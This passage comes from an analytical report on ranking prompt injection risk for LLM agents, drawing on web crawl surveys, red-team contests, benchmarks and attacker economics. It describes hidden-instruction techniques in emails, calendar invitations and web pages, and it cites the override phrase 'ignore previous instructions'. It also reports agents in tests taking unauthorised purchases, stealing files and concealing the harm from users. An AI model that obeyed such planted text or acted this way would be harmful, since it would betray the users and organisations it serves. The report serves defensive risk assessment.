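The two companies also interpret similar evidence differently. Unit 42 rates an instruction to delete a database as critical because it grades attacks by the attacker's intent, explaining that defenders can see little of which attacks succeed. Google thinks the destructive commands it found are unlikely to work and treats most of them as experiments or pranks. Google's approach is better for ranking risks here, because an attack with terrible intent can have almost no expected harm, as when hidden text on a personal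 website orders the end of the world.

Sources also disagree about whether the attacks are organised. The security company Forcepoint ran its own search and, like Google, found no sophisticated coordinated campaign. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint still takes the reuse of templates across several sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found even heavier reuse, with 54 templates covering 95% of their injections, but they say this does not show coordination. People copy a well-known phrase from each other. The search method probably exaggerates the reuse too, since a search for variants of "ignore previous instructions" will mostly find injections with similar wording.

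### What the searches could not see

All of these searches covered only web pages, not email, calendar invitations or documents inside a company. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, because it skips sites that require a login. Google has promised a separate study of social media.

Even on the open web, a careful attacker could stay hidden by showing a planted instruction only to visitors that look like AI agents and serving a harmless page to everyone else, including Common Crawl. Khodayari and colleagues list this among their blind spots, along with instructions in images or in languages other than English. These blind spots all favour skilled attackers, so the searches found a low level of skill partly because of their methods. Unit 42 could see some things that an archive search would miss, such as instructions that a page assembles only after loading.

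The searches also counted attempts, and no one checked whether those attempts worked on an agent in use. The 13 models in Khodayari and colleagues' tests only wrote summaries, so the tests don't show whether a model that can be made to write nonsense in a summary can also be made to send a payment.

The searches show that crude, unselective attacks on the public web are rare and that hardly any of them try to steal. This is evidence against the idea that the incident record hides a huge number of such attacks, but it is almost no evidence about targeted attacks by email.

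### Testing the defence effect

OWASP attributes the low count to heavy spending on defence, an explanation we can call the defence effect. Another invented example shows that this is one of three ways to get the same small number of records.

| | Poor recording | Strong defence | Few attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share that succeed | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Successful attacks | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
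| Share recorded | 0.4% | 40% | 40% |
| Records | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Successful attacks without any defence | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

The last row assumes that 10% of attempts succeed against an undefended agent. We need measurements beyond the four records to tell which column is true. If strong defence is the reason, defenders should have blocked thousands of attempts, and attacks should often succeed where defences are missing. If the threat is small, defenders should have had few attempts to block.

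For the public web, the data on attempts suggest that the threat is small, at least for data theft. They include only thirteen attempts to steal data across 1.2 billion addresses and two further sources, and that count doesn't depend on whether defences work.

Good defences can also discourage attackers from trying, because Florêncio and Herley's mass attacker gives up when too few attempts are profitable. A shortage of attempts is therefore still compatible with the defence effect. Another reason for the shortage, according to Google, is that attackers used to find prompt injection exotic and difficult, and the agents they did fool often failed to carry out the malicious task reliably. On that account, agents were poor targets more because of their incompetence than because of spending on defence.

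For email and other private channels, the companies that run the filters could count blocked attempts. Microsoft's classifier inspects what Copilot reads, so Microsoft could report how many injections it stops per million emails. That figure would be better evidence of how common attacks are than another year of incident records. Neither OWASP's account of the defence effect nor the published accounts of EchoLeak include one. It would need careful interpretation because filters also raise false alarms, and Google's experience with articles about prompt injection suggests there could be many.

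If the defence effect holds, attacks should also succeed often where defences are missing, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Khodayari and colleagues' tests, small models followed 4.2% of planted instructions across all formats and commercial closed models followed 0.6%, a sevenfold difference in the expected direction. But medium-sized open models also followed 0.6%, so the difference may come more from general ability than from spending on security. And 4.2% is not a high rate for models with no extra protection, even allowing for the small models' frequent errors.

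Those tests used mostly crude instructions copied from the web, and skilled attackers do much better. EchoLeak and the similar attacks that Willison lists support the claim that the inherent risk is large. EchoLeak also casts some doubt on the claim that defences are keeping the count low, because it worked against a product with several layers of defence from one of the world's richest software companies. Demonstrations are a biased sample, though, because researchers seldom publish failed attacks.

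A better test would use decoys, as security companies already do for ordinary software. Researchers could give an agent a mailbox, some fake customer records and no special defences, and keep a copy of everything it reads and does. They could then count the attempted attacks and work out what share succeeded. Comparing their records with the reports from a normal monitoring tool would show what share was detected. A second decoy with the usual filters would show how much the filters help. The security team in the earlier example expected 40 planted instructions a year in one agent's email. If the decoy received none, the team would have to lower its estimate a lot. Decoys would miss attacks aimed at specific companies, though, because attackers don't target a company that doesn't exist.

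On present evidence, the three explanations probably apply to different attacks. Few attempts seems the best explanation for the low number of recorded thefts through public web pages. Strong defence may well help explain why few attacks are recorded against the large commercial assistants, whose owners filter what the assistants read. Poor recording is the most worrying possibility for agents that companies assemble themselves, because these agents may have neither good filters nor anyone checking whether attacks succeed. Existing measurements are not enough to support OWASP's single explanation for the whole count.

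### Whether working defences should lower the rank

Even if OWASP is right that defences keep the number of successful attacks down, a supporter of ranking by frequency can object that this low residual risk is a reason to rank prompt injection lower. The usual reply is that the danger would return as soon as the defenders stopped.

Both sides are right, one about whether to add defences and the other about whether to keep the existing ones. If each successful attack in the strong-defence column costs $5,000 and the defences cost $1 million a year, the ten remaining attacks cost $50,000. No additional defence could save more than that, so new money should go elsewhere. But if the company dropped its defences, 1,000 attacks would succeed, at a cost of $5 million. It would save $1 million on defence but lose an extra $4.95 million to attacks. The company should therefore give prompt injection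 low priority for new spending, but its existing defences should be among the last things it cuts.

OWASP's readers often have no defences to keep or extend, because the list is meant partly for developers who are still designing a system. The incident record mostly reflects systems that other people have already protected, so it would mislead someone building a first agent into treating a large danger as a small one. Inherent risk is the more useful figure for such a reader, and this is probably the best argument for leaving prompt injection in first place.

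This argument needs qualifying because few developers start without any protections. An agent built on a commercial model has whatever resistance to attack the model's maker trained into it, and developers are unlikely to remove that to save money. The relevant figure is therefore the risk with only the default protections in place, which lies between inherent and residual risk.

Applied without limit, the reply would also keep every danger that anyone has ever controlled at the top of the list. SQL injection, for example, would come back if programmers stopped using parameterised queries. It doesn't need much attention today because the protection takes little effort, comes built into ordinary tools and rarely lapses. Protection against prompt injection, by contrast, depends on people continually updating filters and keeping permissions narrow. A new tool or a hurried change of settings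 can undo it within hours, with no immediate change in the incident count.

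## Do past attack rates predict future ones?

A company could use even a complete record of last year's prompt injection attacks to predict next year's only if attackers' costs, rewards and targets stayed roughly the same. In ordinary software, they often do. For example, the share of catalogued flaws that attackers exploit has held steady, and in July 2026 F5 Labs still recorded attacks on several old flaws in PHP, Microsoft Exchange and other products. For LLM agents, attackers' costs, rewards and targets may all be changing at once.

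### When an attack becomes worthwhile

Florêncio and Herley argued that most openings go unused because criminals who work for money attack only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. An unused opening can therefore suddenly become popular if the expected gain rises or the cost falls enough.

In an invented example, a criminal emails false invoices to companies whose AI agents pay bills. One email in 500 gets an agent to pay $500, so each email brings in $1.00 on average. Producing an email that gets past the filters costs $1.10. The criminal can send a million emails a month. Using them for ordinary phishing, which targets people, would instead make a profit of $0.15 per email.

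| Cost per email | Profit per email | Monthly profit from attacking agents | Monthly profit from phishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | −$0.10 | −$100,000 | $150,000 | Phishing |
| $0.88 (20% lower) | $0.12 | $120,000 | $150,000 | Phishing |
| $0.77 (30% lower) | $0.23 | $230,000 | $150,000 | Attacking agents |

A 30% fall in cost raises the number of successful attacks from zero to 2,000 a month, even though the agents are no easier to fool. A change in the targets can have the same effect. If companies let twice as many agents pay bills, so that one email in 250 succeeds, the criminal makes $0.90 per email even at the original cost.

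The attack count is zero in the first two rows, and it would also be zero if each email cost $20. So a team can't tell from an empty record whether a weakness is just short of profitable or nowhere near it. They have to estimate the attacker's costs and gains. Real criminals differ in skill and equipment, so attacks would increase less abruptly in practice than they do here. Spies and vandals may attack at a loss, but they also have limited time and tend to prefer easier methods.

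### Four precedents

Attackers didn't widely exploit some weaknesses until years after they were first described. Jeff Forristal described SQL injection in the hacker magazine *Phrack* in December 1998. In 2008 attackers automated it, using search engines to find vulnerable websites and planting malicious code on hundreds of thousands of pages. The following year US prosecutors charged Albert Gonzalez with using SQL injection in a scheme that stole more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland Payment Systems and other companies. Attack counts from 1999 would have been a poor guide to either event.

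Malicious Office macros, which are small programs stored inside documents, followed a similar course. Harold Highland warned in 1989 that macros could carry viruses, but Concept, the first macro virus to spread widely in Word documents, didn't appear until 1995. In March 1999 the Melissa virus emailed itself to up to 50 people in each victim's address book. Macro attacks later declined, then returned around 2014 as a way to install banking malware. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros by default in files from the internet, and many criminals switched to other file types. A forecast based on the previous few years of macro attacks would have been wrong each time the trend changed.

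Spectre is a precedent for the opposite view, that attacks can stay rare even when exposure is wide. In January 2018 researchers disclosed this group of flaws, which affected almost every modern processor and let one program read another's secrets. Exploit code later circulated, but hardly any confirmed attacks on victims followed. An attacker must first get code running on the victim's machine, and the attack then leaks data slowly and needs tuning to the processor. Someone who can already run code there usually has easier ways to steal data. The evidence is imperfect, because Spectre attacks leave few traces and makers of browsers and operating systems began releasing protections almost immediately.

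Researchers have studied the fourth case, adversarial images, more directly. An adversarial image contains small changes that make a vision model misread it. An attacker can choose these changes by computing the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to each change in the input. Researchers have known since 2013 that deep-learning models are vulnerable to this attack, and have since published thousands of papers on it. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for the attack outside the laboratory.

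They first searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Apruzzese wrote in slides about the study that the database contained no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples.

The researchers then examined a commercial detector that uses image classifiers to recognise phishing pages. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages imitating the 40 most targeted domains and marked 9,174 of them as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of those until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had confused the detector with simple tricks that phishers had used for decades. They had blurred the logo on 23 pages, cropped it on 20 and left out the company's name on 16.

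Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove how an attacker made a given image. Their sample also contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. A very good adversarial image would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so analysts would never see it. But the simple tricks do show that criminals had an easier option. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still reports no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients to evade detection. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it adds little independent support.

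Forecasts based on exposure did badly here. In 2020 the research company Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues, who quote the prediction, found nothing close to that share.

The effort an attack takes, compared with other ways to get the same result, explains why the four cases turned out differently better than the number of vulnerable systems does, since Spectre affected more machines than SQL injection did. An attacker could reuse one SQL injection against thousands of sites and collect the data directly, and one infected document could work on anyone who opened it. Phishers didn't need gradients because blurring a logo was enough. Real systems can also have several defences besides the model. Facebook's spam detection has four layers, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell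 which layer was responsible.

Four cases chosen with hindsight, two for each side, can't give the odds that the next weakness will be widely exploited, but they suggest what to look for. Like SQL injection and macros, prompt injection lets an attacker write one message and send it to thousands of targets without any prior access. But as with adversarial images, criminals have an easier option, because people still fall for ordinary phishing. Which resemblance matters more depends on how attackers' costs and gains change.

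### How the cost of attack is changing

Much of the cost of an attack is skilled labor. Apruzzese and colleagues show this with a 2021 contest in which teams had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors. The winners needed only 320 queries, but two people worked on the problem for 42 days. One person working alone used 608 queries and finished in 12 days. The second attack would probably cost a criminal much less.

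AI reduces this kind of cost. *The WordPress Chain Massacre* (Ryan A., 2026) describes how security researchers used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to build a follow-up to an attack on the website software WordPress. The work would usually take a skilled operator a few weeks, and they finished in under an hour. This was one task, chosen by experts who knew what to ask for, so it doesn't show the average saving. But even a much smaller saving would exceed the 30% in the invented example.

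Criminals are also using AI to attack in bulk. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an operation that used Claude Code and another AI tool, OpenClaw, to help exploit React2Shell, a flaw in widely used software for building websites. It scanned millions of targets and confirmed more than 900 successful exploits, or fewer than one in a thousand. A rate that low can be profitable only if each attempt costs very little. The operator then sorted the victims and concentrated on some.

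Some attackers don't pay for the AI they use. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that a hacking tool sold on criminal forums runs on stolen API keys, so its AI use is charged to someone else's account.

Attackers have also become faster. Google's threat researchers measure the average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation of the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that it fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that exploitation began before the patch came out, which Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* describes as routine.

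The average would be −7 days if attackers exploited one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, so it doesn't show that they reach most flaws a week early. It also covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it is compatible with the steady share of exploited flaws. So past data can still be a good guide to how many flaws attackers will exploit, even if it is a poor guide to how long a team has to fix them.

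### Criminal tools for prompt injection

When hacking ordinary software gets cheaper, prompt injection doesn't automatically become more attractive, because the alternatives to it have also become cheaper. More direct evidence comes from *Notes from Underground*, a study of criminal forums by Proofpoint, which sells email security. In July 2026 it found people advertising tools that produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month.

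One tool writes instructions in white text on a white background, which a person won't notice but an email assistant will read. Another hides them in the agenda of a meeting invitation. The victim's calendar adds the invitation automatically, and an agent that summarises it may obey an instruction to upload financial data and then delete the evidence. Some of the tools may not work. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would act on text in the part of a PDF where one tool put it.

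Ready-made tools matter because developing an attack has a cost of its own. An attacker recovers that cost only if

number of attempts × (expected gain per attempt − cost per attempt) > cost of developing the attack

At the $0.23 profit per email in the example above, a criminal who spent $20,000 developing a tool would need to send about 87,000 emails to break even. One who rented a tool for $150 would need to send about 650. Renting therefore makes smaller campaigns profitable, provided the tool works.

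An advertisement for a tool doesn't show that anyone has bought it or used it successfully. Proofpoint describes the techniques as experimental, and *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) notes that the company had not established wide exploitation. Proofpoint guesses that criminals have little reason to change methods while attacks on people work so well. There are some signs that criminals are starting to change methods. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026), the security company Zscaler reports websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency, and Google saw malicious injections on the web rise by 32% over the winter. Neither finding shows that the attacks make money.

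Attackers probably gain more from each successful attack than they used to. Underhill writes that organisations are giving agents more access to confidential information and business software, which fits the rise of excessive agency in OWASP's list. More agents also let attackers spread the cost of a tool over more targets. Underhill gives no figures for either trend, so nobody can put this change into the formula precisely. But its direction is fairly clear, and last year's attack rate is more likely to underestimate the future rate than to overestimate it.

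### The PHP flaws of October 2026

When attackers' opportunities change, the expected attacks don't always follow. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two flaws known together as PHP2Shell. Either could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in, and both scored 9.2 for severity. Details had leaked the day before. Few flaws could have ranked higher by exposure alone, and many in the industry prepared for mass attacks.

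*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell to 17 October. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed.

CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) gives the most detailed picture of these attempts. CrowdSec sells a filter that blocks such requests, and from 21 to 25 October its sensors blocked 10,073 of them from 1,187 internet addresses. Half the addresses sent only one request. The known techniques need several requests to the same server, and only 24 addresses sent ten or more to one sensor. On the Thursday, 405 new addresses appeared within five hours, and 72% of those had recently attacked React2Shell. CrowdSec concludes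 that an existing group of machines, which did not return afterwards, had switched targets for a morning.

By the afternoon of 26 October, the only known successful attacks had hit decoy servers. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that attackers ran 35 commands on decoys operated by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity. Karimi had set up the servers in a way that favoured the attack, so this proved that exploitation was possible but not that it was reliable. Unit 42 had linked a breach at a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the statement because it couldn't confirm the connection.

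That same day, CISA added both flaws to its KEV catalogue without naming victims or describing its evidence, as Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*. The Israeli security company Dream said that attackers had taken full control of 25 servers, some linked to the US government. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, gives the number as 24 firewalls in four countries. Even if Dream is right, a couple of dozen victims is far from the mass attack people had feared. On 27 October, Alspach (2026) still wrote in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that mass exploitation had not happened.

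CrowdSec's explanation is that no public exploit worked reliably on an ordinary PHP installation. Both flaws gave attackers a huge number of targets, but only React2Shell was easy to exploit. Darktrace's *React2Shell* reports that a working public exploit appeared within 30 hours of the patch in December 2025, and CrowdSec saw the number of attacking addresses grow 27-fold between the second and sixth days.

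Patching and shutdowns may also have prevented some attacks on PHP, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Arghire reports that many servers were running outdated versions. The danger also remained. SC Media UK reports that the security company Trail of Bits had a private exploit that its chief executive said worked on ordinary configurations. Publication of something similar could have suddenly made attacks easier for everyone. Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack Path*, reports that a further flaw reopened the same route in November. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had overreacted.

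In this case, an exposure ranking overstated the first week's losses, but so would a ranking based on attempted attacks, which are what EPSS predicts. A count of successful attacks would have come closest to the actual losses, but it would have given no warning if a reliable exploit had appeared.

### How quickly frequency methods catch up

The developers of EPSS retrain it on newer attacks and update its scores every day, so supporters of ranking by frequency can reply that their models don't depend on attackers staying the same. But retraining can account for new attacker behavior only after the attacks begin. EPSS also had no score for the PHP flaws during the first four days of attempts, because their CVE entries had not yet come out.

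The length of the data window adds to the delay. Suppose the monthly chance of attack on some type of flaw jumps from 1% to 10%. A simple 12-month average would rise to only 1.75% after one month and 5.5% after six. EPSS uses much more information than this average and may adapt sooner, but it doesn't cover a home-built payment agent, which has no CVE.

Whether a team can afford to wait depends mostly on how long it would take to respond. Suppose a protective measure costs $5,000 and a successful attack would cost $200,000. Once attackers take up the weakness, an unprotected company has a 0.1% chance of falling victim each day. If the team waits, it pays nothing unless the attacks start, but then it must pay for the measure and also bear the risk until the measure is in place. Waiting is cheaper as long as

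chance that attacks start < cost of measure / (cost of measure + expected loss during the delay)

| Situation | Delay | Expected loss during the delay | Wait if the chance of attacks is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch, with attacks noticed at once | 3 days | $600 | 89% |
| A patch, with attacks noticed after 60 days | 63 days | $12,200 | 29% |
| A redesign of an agent's permissions, with attacks noticed at once | 90 days | $17,200 | 23% |

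If a team can patch a flaw in three days, it is sensible to wait for evidence of attacks unless they are nearly certain. This supports using EPSS and KEV for most ordinary software, especially since other companies are likely to be attacked first and report it. Waiting is much harder to justify when protection takes months to build or attacks go unnoticed, and both may be true of agents that companies assemble themselves. Teams can also safely wait less time when the possible loss is larger, so an agent that could leak every customer's records needs protection at a lower chance of attack than one that could only spoil a summary.

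## How often does exposure lead to compromise or loss?

Exposure scores are useful for ranking risks only if more exposed systems tend to suffer more harm. For ordinary software, insurers and researchers can check this by comparing scans of a company's internet-facing systems with its later breaches. LLM agents have too few recorded breaches for that comparison, but tests show how often attacks on them succeed.

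### Breaches and insurance claims in ordinary systems

Coalition, a cyber insurer, scans its customers' systems from outside and knows which customers later make a claim. For 2023 it reported that companies with an internet-facing Cisco ASA, a device that provides a firewall and remote access, were nearly five times as likely to make a claim. Companies with internet-facing Fortinet devices were about twice as likely. These figures concern real losses, but Coalition also sells security services and gains if customers worry about such devices. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the device from the effect of the kind of company that owns one. Larger companies may be more likely to run these devices, and they have more employees to deceive and more money to steal.

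Most exposed companies can still go unharmed even with a fivefold difference in claim rates. If 1.5% of companies without the device made a claim in a year, about 7.5% of those with it would. An insurer with thousands of customers can use the difference to set prices, but one company can't conclude from it that a breach is likely.

In 2015 Yang Liu and colleagues trained a model to forecast breaches from 258 features that outsiders can measure. These included badly configured servers, as well as spam, phishing and scanning from each organisation's network. The model identified 90% of the organisations that later had a reported incident and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Some of the researchers had ties to QuadMetrics, a company that sold such forecasts.

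If 2% of 10,000 organisations had an incident in a year, the model would flag 180 of the 200 victims and 980 organisations that had no incident. Fewer than one in six flagged organisations would be victims, but that is still nearly eight times the average rate, so the model is useful for ranking. It doesn't measure only exposure, though, because a network that sends spam may already be under an attacker's control.

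Marie Vasek, John Wadleigh and Tyler Moore compared hacked web servers with a random sample of about 200,000 servers. Servers running WordPress or Joomla, two popular programs for managing websites, were more likely to be hacked than servers without such a program. But servers with outdated versions of WordPress were less likely to be hacked than those with recent versions, even though old versions usually have more known flaws. A score that counted known flaws would have ranked these two groups in the wrong order. The researchers suggest that too few sites still ran the old versions to interest attackers, an effect that Florêncio and Herley's economic argument predicts.

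### What an attack success rate counts

For agents, testers can measure the step between an attempt and a compromise. They might give an email agent an ordinary task, plant an instruction in one of the messages and check whether the agent carries it out. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal in a test:

attack success rate = successful attempts / all attempts

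Testers count exposure and compromise in different ways. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times, a rate of 3.4%. The paper gives an overall success rate of 12.7%, apparently because it divides by user sessions, which can each include several attempts.

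The measured success rate also depends on what counts as success. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later Gray Swan contest with 464 participants, 13 models and 271,588 attempts. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those attempts met the other conditions, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. The 16% figure is the right one for a company that wants to know how often an agent would do harm, whether or not the user noticed.

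### Why repeated attempts matter

A low success rate can still give a persistent attacker a good chance. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634, or about 63%.

Independence means that one failed attack doesn't affect the next one's chance of success. In practice, an agent that resists one attack will often resist similar ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan benchmark results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that show how much this dependence matters.

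| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The formula's estimate is close for ten attempts but far too high for 100. By then the attacks had succeeded in most of the easy cases, and the remaining cases were harder.

Attackers also reuse ideas. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of successful attacks may contain the same attack many times. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies from their data but still found 63 successful attacks from one participant that were small variations on one template. The template worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and on nine models. These 63 successes are little better than one as evidence of how many different weaknesses the models have.

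Agents with the same average rate can carry very different risks. Suppose one agent has a 1% chance of following any planted instruction, on every task. Another is vulnerable during only one task in ten, but during those tasks it has a 10% chance of following each planted instruction. Both average 1% per attempt. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts during a single task, without knowing which tasks are vulnerable, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once against the first agent and a 10% chance against the second.

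The rate a team should use depends on the attacker it expects. A criminal who sends one message to each of 10,000 agents can expect 100 successes if the success rate per attempt is 1%, whether or not the attempts are independent. A spy who wants one company's files may keep trying for months, so the success rate after many attempts is more relevant. Teams should record both rates, because the ranking of two agents may reverse as the number of attempts rises.

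### Attacks adapted to the target

Tests that reuse old attacks can make an agent look much safer than it is. CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI systems, describes an example in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It tested agents running on a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model from October 2024 in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the simulated tasks to design attacks for this model. On tasks held back for the test, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

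The new attacks also worked in three simulated environments that the testers hadn't designed them for, so an attacker may not need to know much about a company's own systems. The model is now two years old, so 81% is a poor estimate for a current one. But the gap between 11% and 81% is a good reason to ask how hard the testers tried before accepting any low figure.

CAISI also repeated five attacks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, an attack would almost certainly succeed at least once in 25 tries. But 57% was an average, and the agent pursued some of the five goals much more readily than others.

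Attack quality also made a large difference in *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025), which compared 34 models using the best 210 of 194,331 attacks collected through an online game. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully an attack reached its goal, those 210 averaged 0.56 across models, while the attacks released to the public averaged 0.18. The lead authors work for Lakera, which sells protection for AI systems.

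Even a result of zero needs this caution. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios in the company's tests. By the rule of three, the true rate for similar scenarios and attacks could be as high as about 2.3%, and that bound doesn't cover better attacks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes the company's benchmark as the only known one with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that others miss, but if it is right, anyone relying on the other benchmarks would have seen a rate of zero for a model that attackers can fool.

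### How much success varies between agents

Exposure alone would rank agents well if they all resisted attacks about equally. Several tests measured how resistance changes with the model, the setting or the defences. Dziemian and colleagues gave 13 models the same kinds of task. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards (developer reports on a model's abilities and safety tests), compares three Claude models on a browser test without added safeguards. VentureBeat reports results for one model in two settings, and Anthropic tested its models in a browser with and without safeguards. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's figures for direct and indirect attacks on one model.

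| What changed | Lower success rate | Higher success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, in a public contest | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Model, in a browser test | 0.68% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 80.41% (Claude Opus 4.6) | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Setting, for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts | 0% (restricted coding) | 78.6% (graphical interface) | VentureBeat |
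| Safeguards, for Opus 4.5 in a browser | 1.4% (with safeguards) | 8.0% (without) | Anthropic |
| Route, for GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% (direct) | 2.87% (indirect) | Cross |

Each row compares like with like, but figures from different rows aren't comparable because the tests used different attacks and numbers of attempts.

Attack success rates varied 17-fold across models in one test and more than 100-fold in another. Buyers can't rely on a model's size or its use of reasoning to tell which model is safer. Bazinska and colleagues found no meaningful link between size and security. They found that most models resisted attacks better when they reasoned before answering, but the 2025 contest found no consistent benefit from reasoning.

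Test results are more consistent for model families than for individual models. Claude models did best in both the 2026 contest and Bazinska and colleagues' benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted attacks slightly better than Claude Haiku 4.5 in the contest, but Haiku ranked first in the benchmark. Rankings also changed with the type of task, so a company should test a model on tasks like the ones its agent will do.

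Results can change quickly as developers release new models. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest agent safety gains over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection. On a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%, according to The Decoder. In September 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect prompt injection. But newer models aren't always safer. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises the company for playing down the finding that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective against prompt injection. A team that replaces an agent's model should therefore rerun the tests, even if the agent's channels and permissions stay the same.

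Success rates also depend on whether an attack is direct or indirect. For GPT-6 Sol, about one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded, compared with one in 10,000 direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern for an earlier OpenAI model. In the 2025 contest, indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. When the goal was a forbidden action, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

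These comparisons don't show whether a hidden instruction is more dangerous in an email than in a web page or calendar invitation. They also don't isolate the effect of permissions. Contests let participants choose their targets, and the model, task and attacker often vary together. A ranking requires tests that change one factor at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes a 14-model study that takes this approach.

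CAISI's five goals show that more harmful attacks can succeed less often. Agents often ran a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. They were much less likely to complete an attack that stole the user's largest files, deleted the originals and demanded a ransom. A team can't dismiss the ransom attack just because its success rate is low, since one success could do more damage than many harmless emails sent to strangers.

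### When robustness reverses an exposure ranking

Suppose agent A reads 100,000 emails a year and agent B reads 20,000. One email in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, and a successful attack causes the same loss with either agent. A follows 0.5% of planted instructions and B follows 8.5%, the lowest and highest rates in the 2026 contest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Emails read per year | 100,000 | 20,000 |
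| Attempts per year | 10 | 2 |
| Attack success rate | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.05 | 0.17 |

A has five times B's exposure, but the expected number of successful attacks is more than three times as high for B because attacks on B are 17 times as likely to succeed. Ranking them by exposure therefore gives the wrong order. It would give the right order if A read more than 17 times as many emails as B.

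Even within one company, agents that run on the same model may differ widely in how easily they are fooled. In restricted coding tasks, 200 attempts to fool Opus 4.6 produced no successes, while a single attempt in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. A bank whose forty agents all used Opus 4.6 could therefore have some that were very hard to fool and others that were easy. Counting their paths from channels to actions, or checking them for the lethal trifecta, wouldn't reveal the difference.

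The bank doesn't need a precise success rate for every agent. Dziemian and colleagues found that the models' ranking stayed largely stable during the contest, although they advise against treating the rates as measures of security in real use. When they reran 2,679 successful attacks on every compatible model, Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust model in the contest, did better than two others. The bank could therefore sort its agents into a few broad groups by test result and rank them within each group by exposure.

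### How often real attackers try

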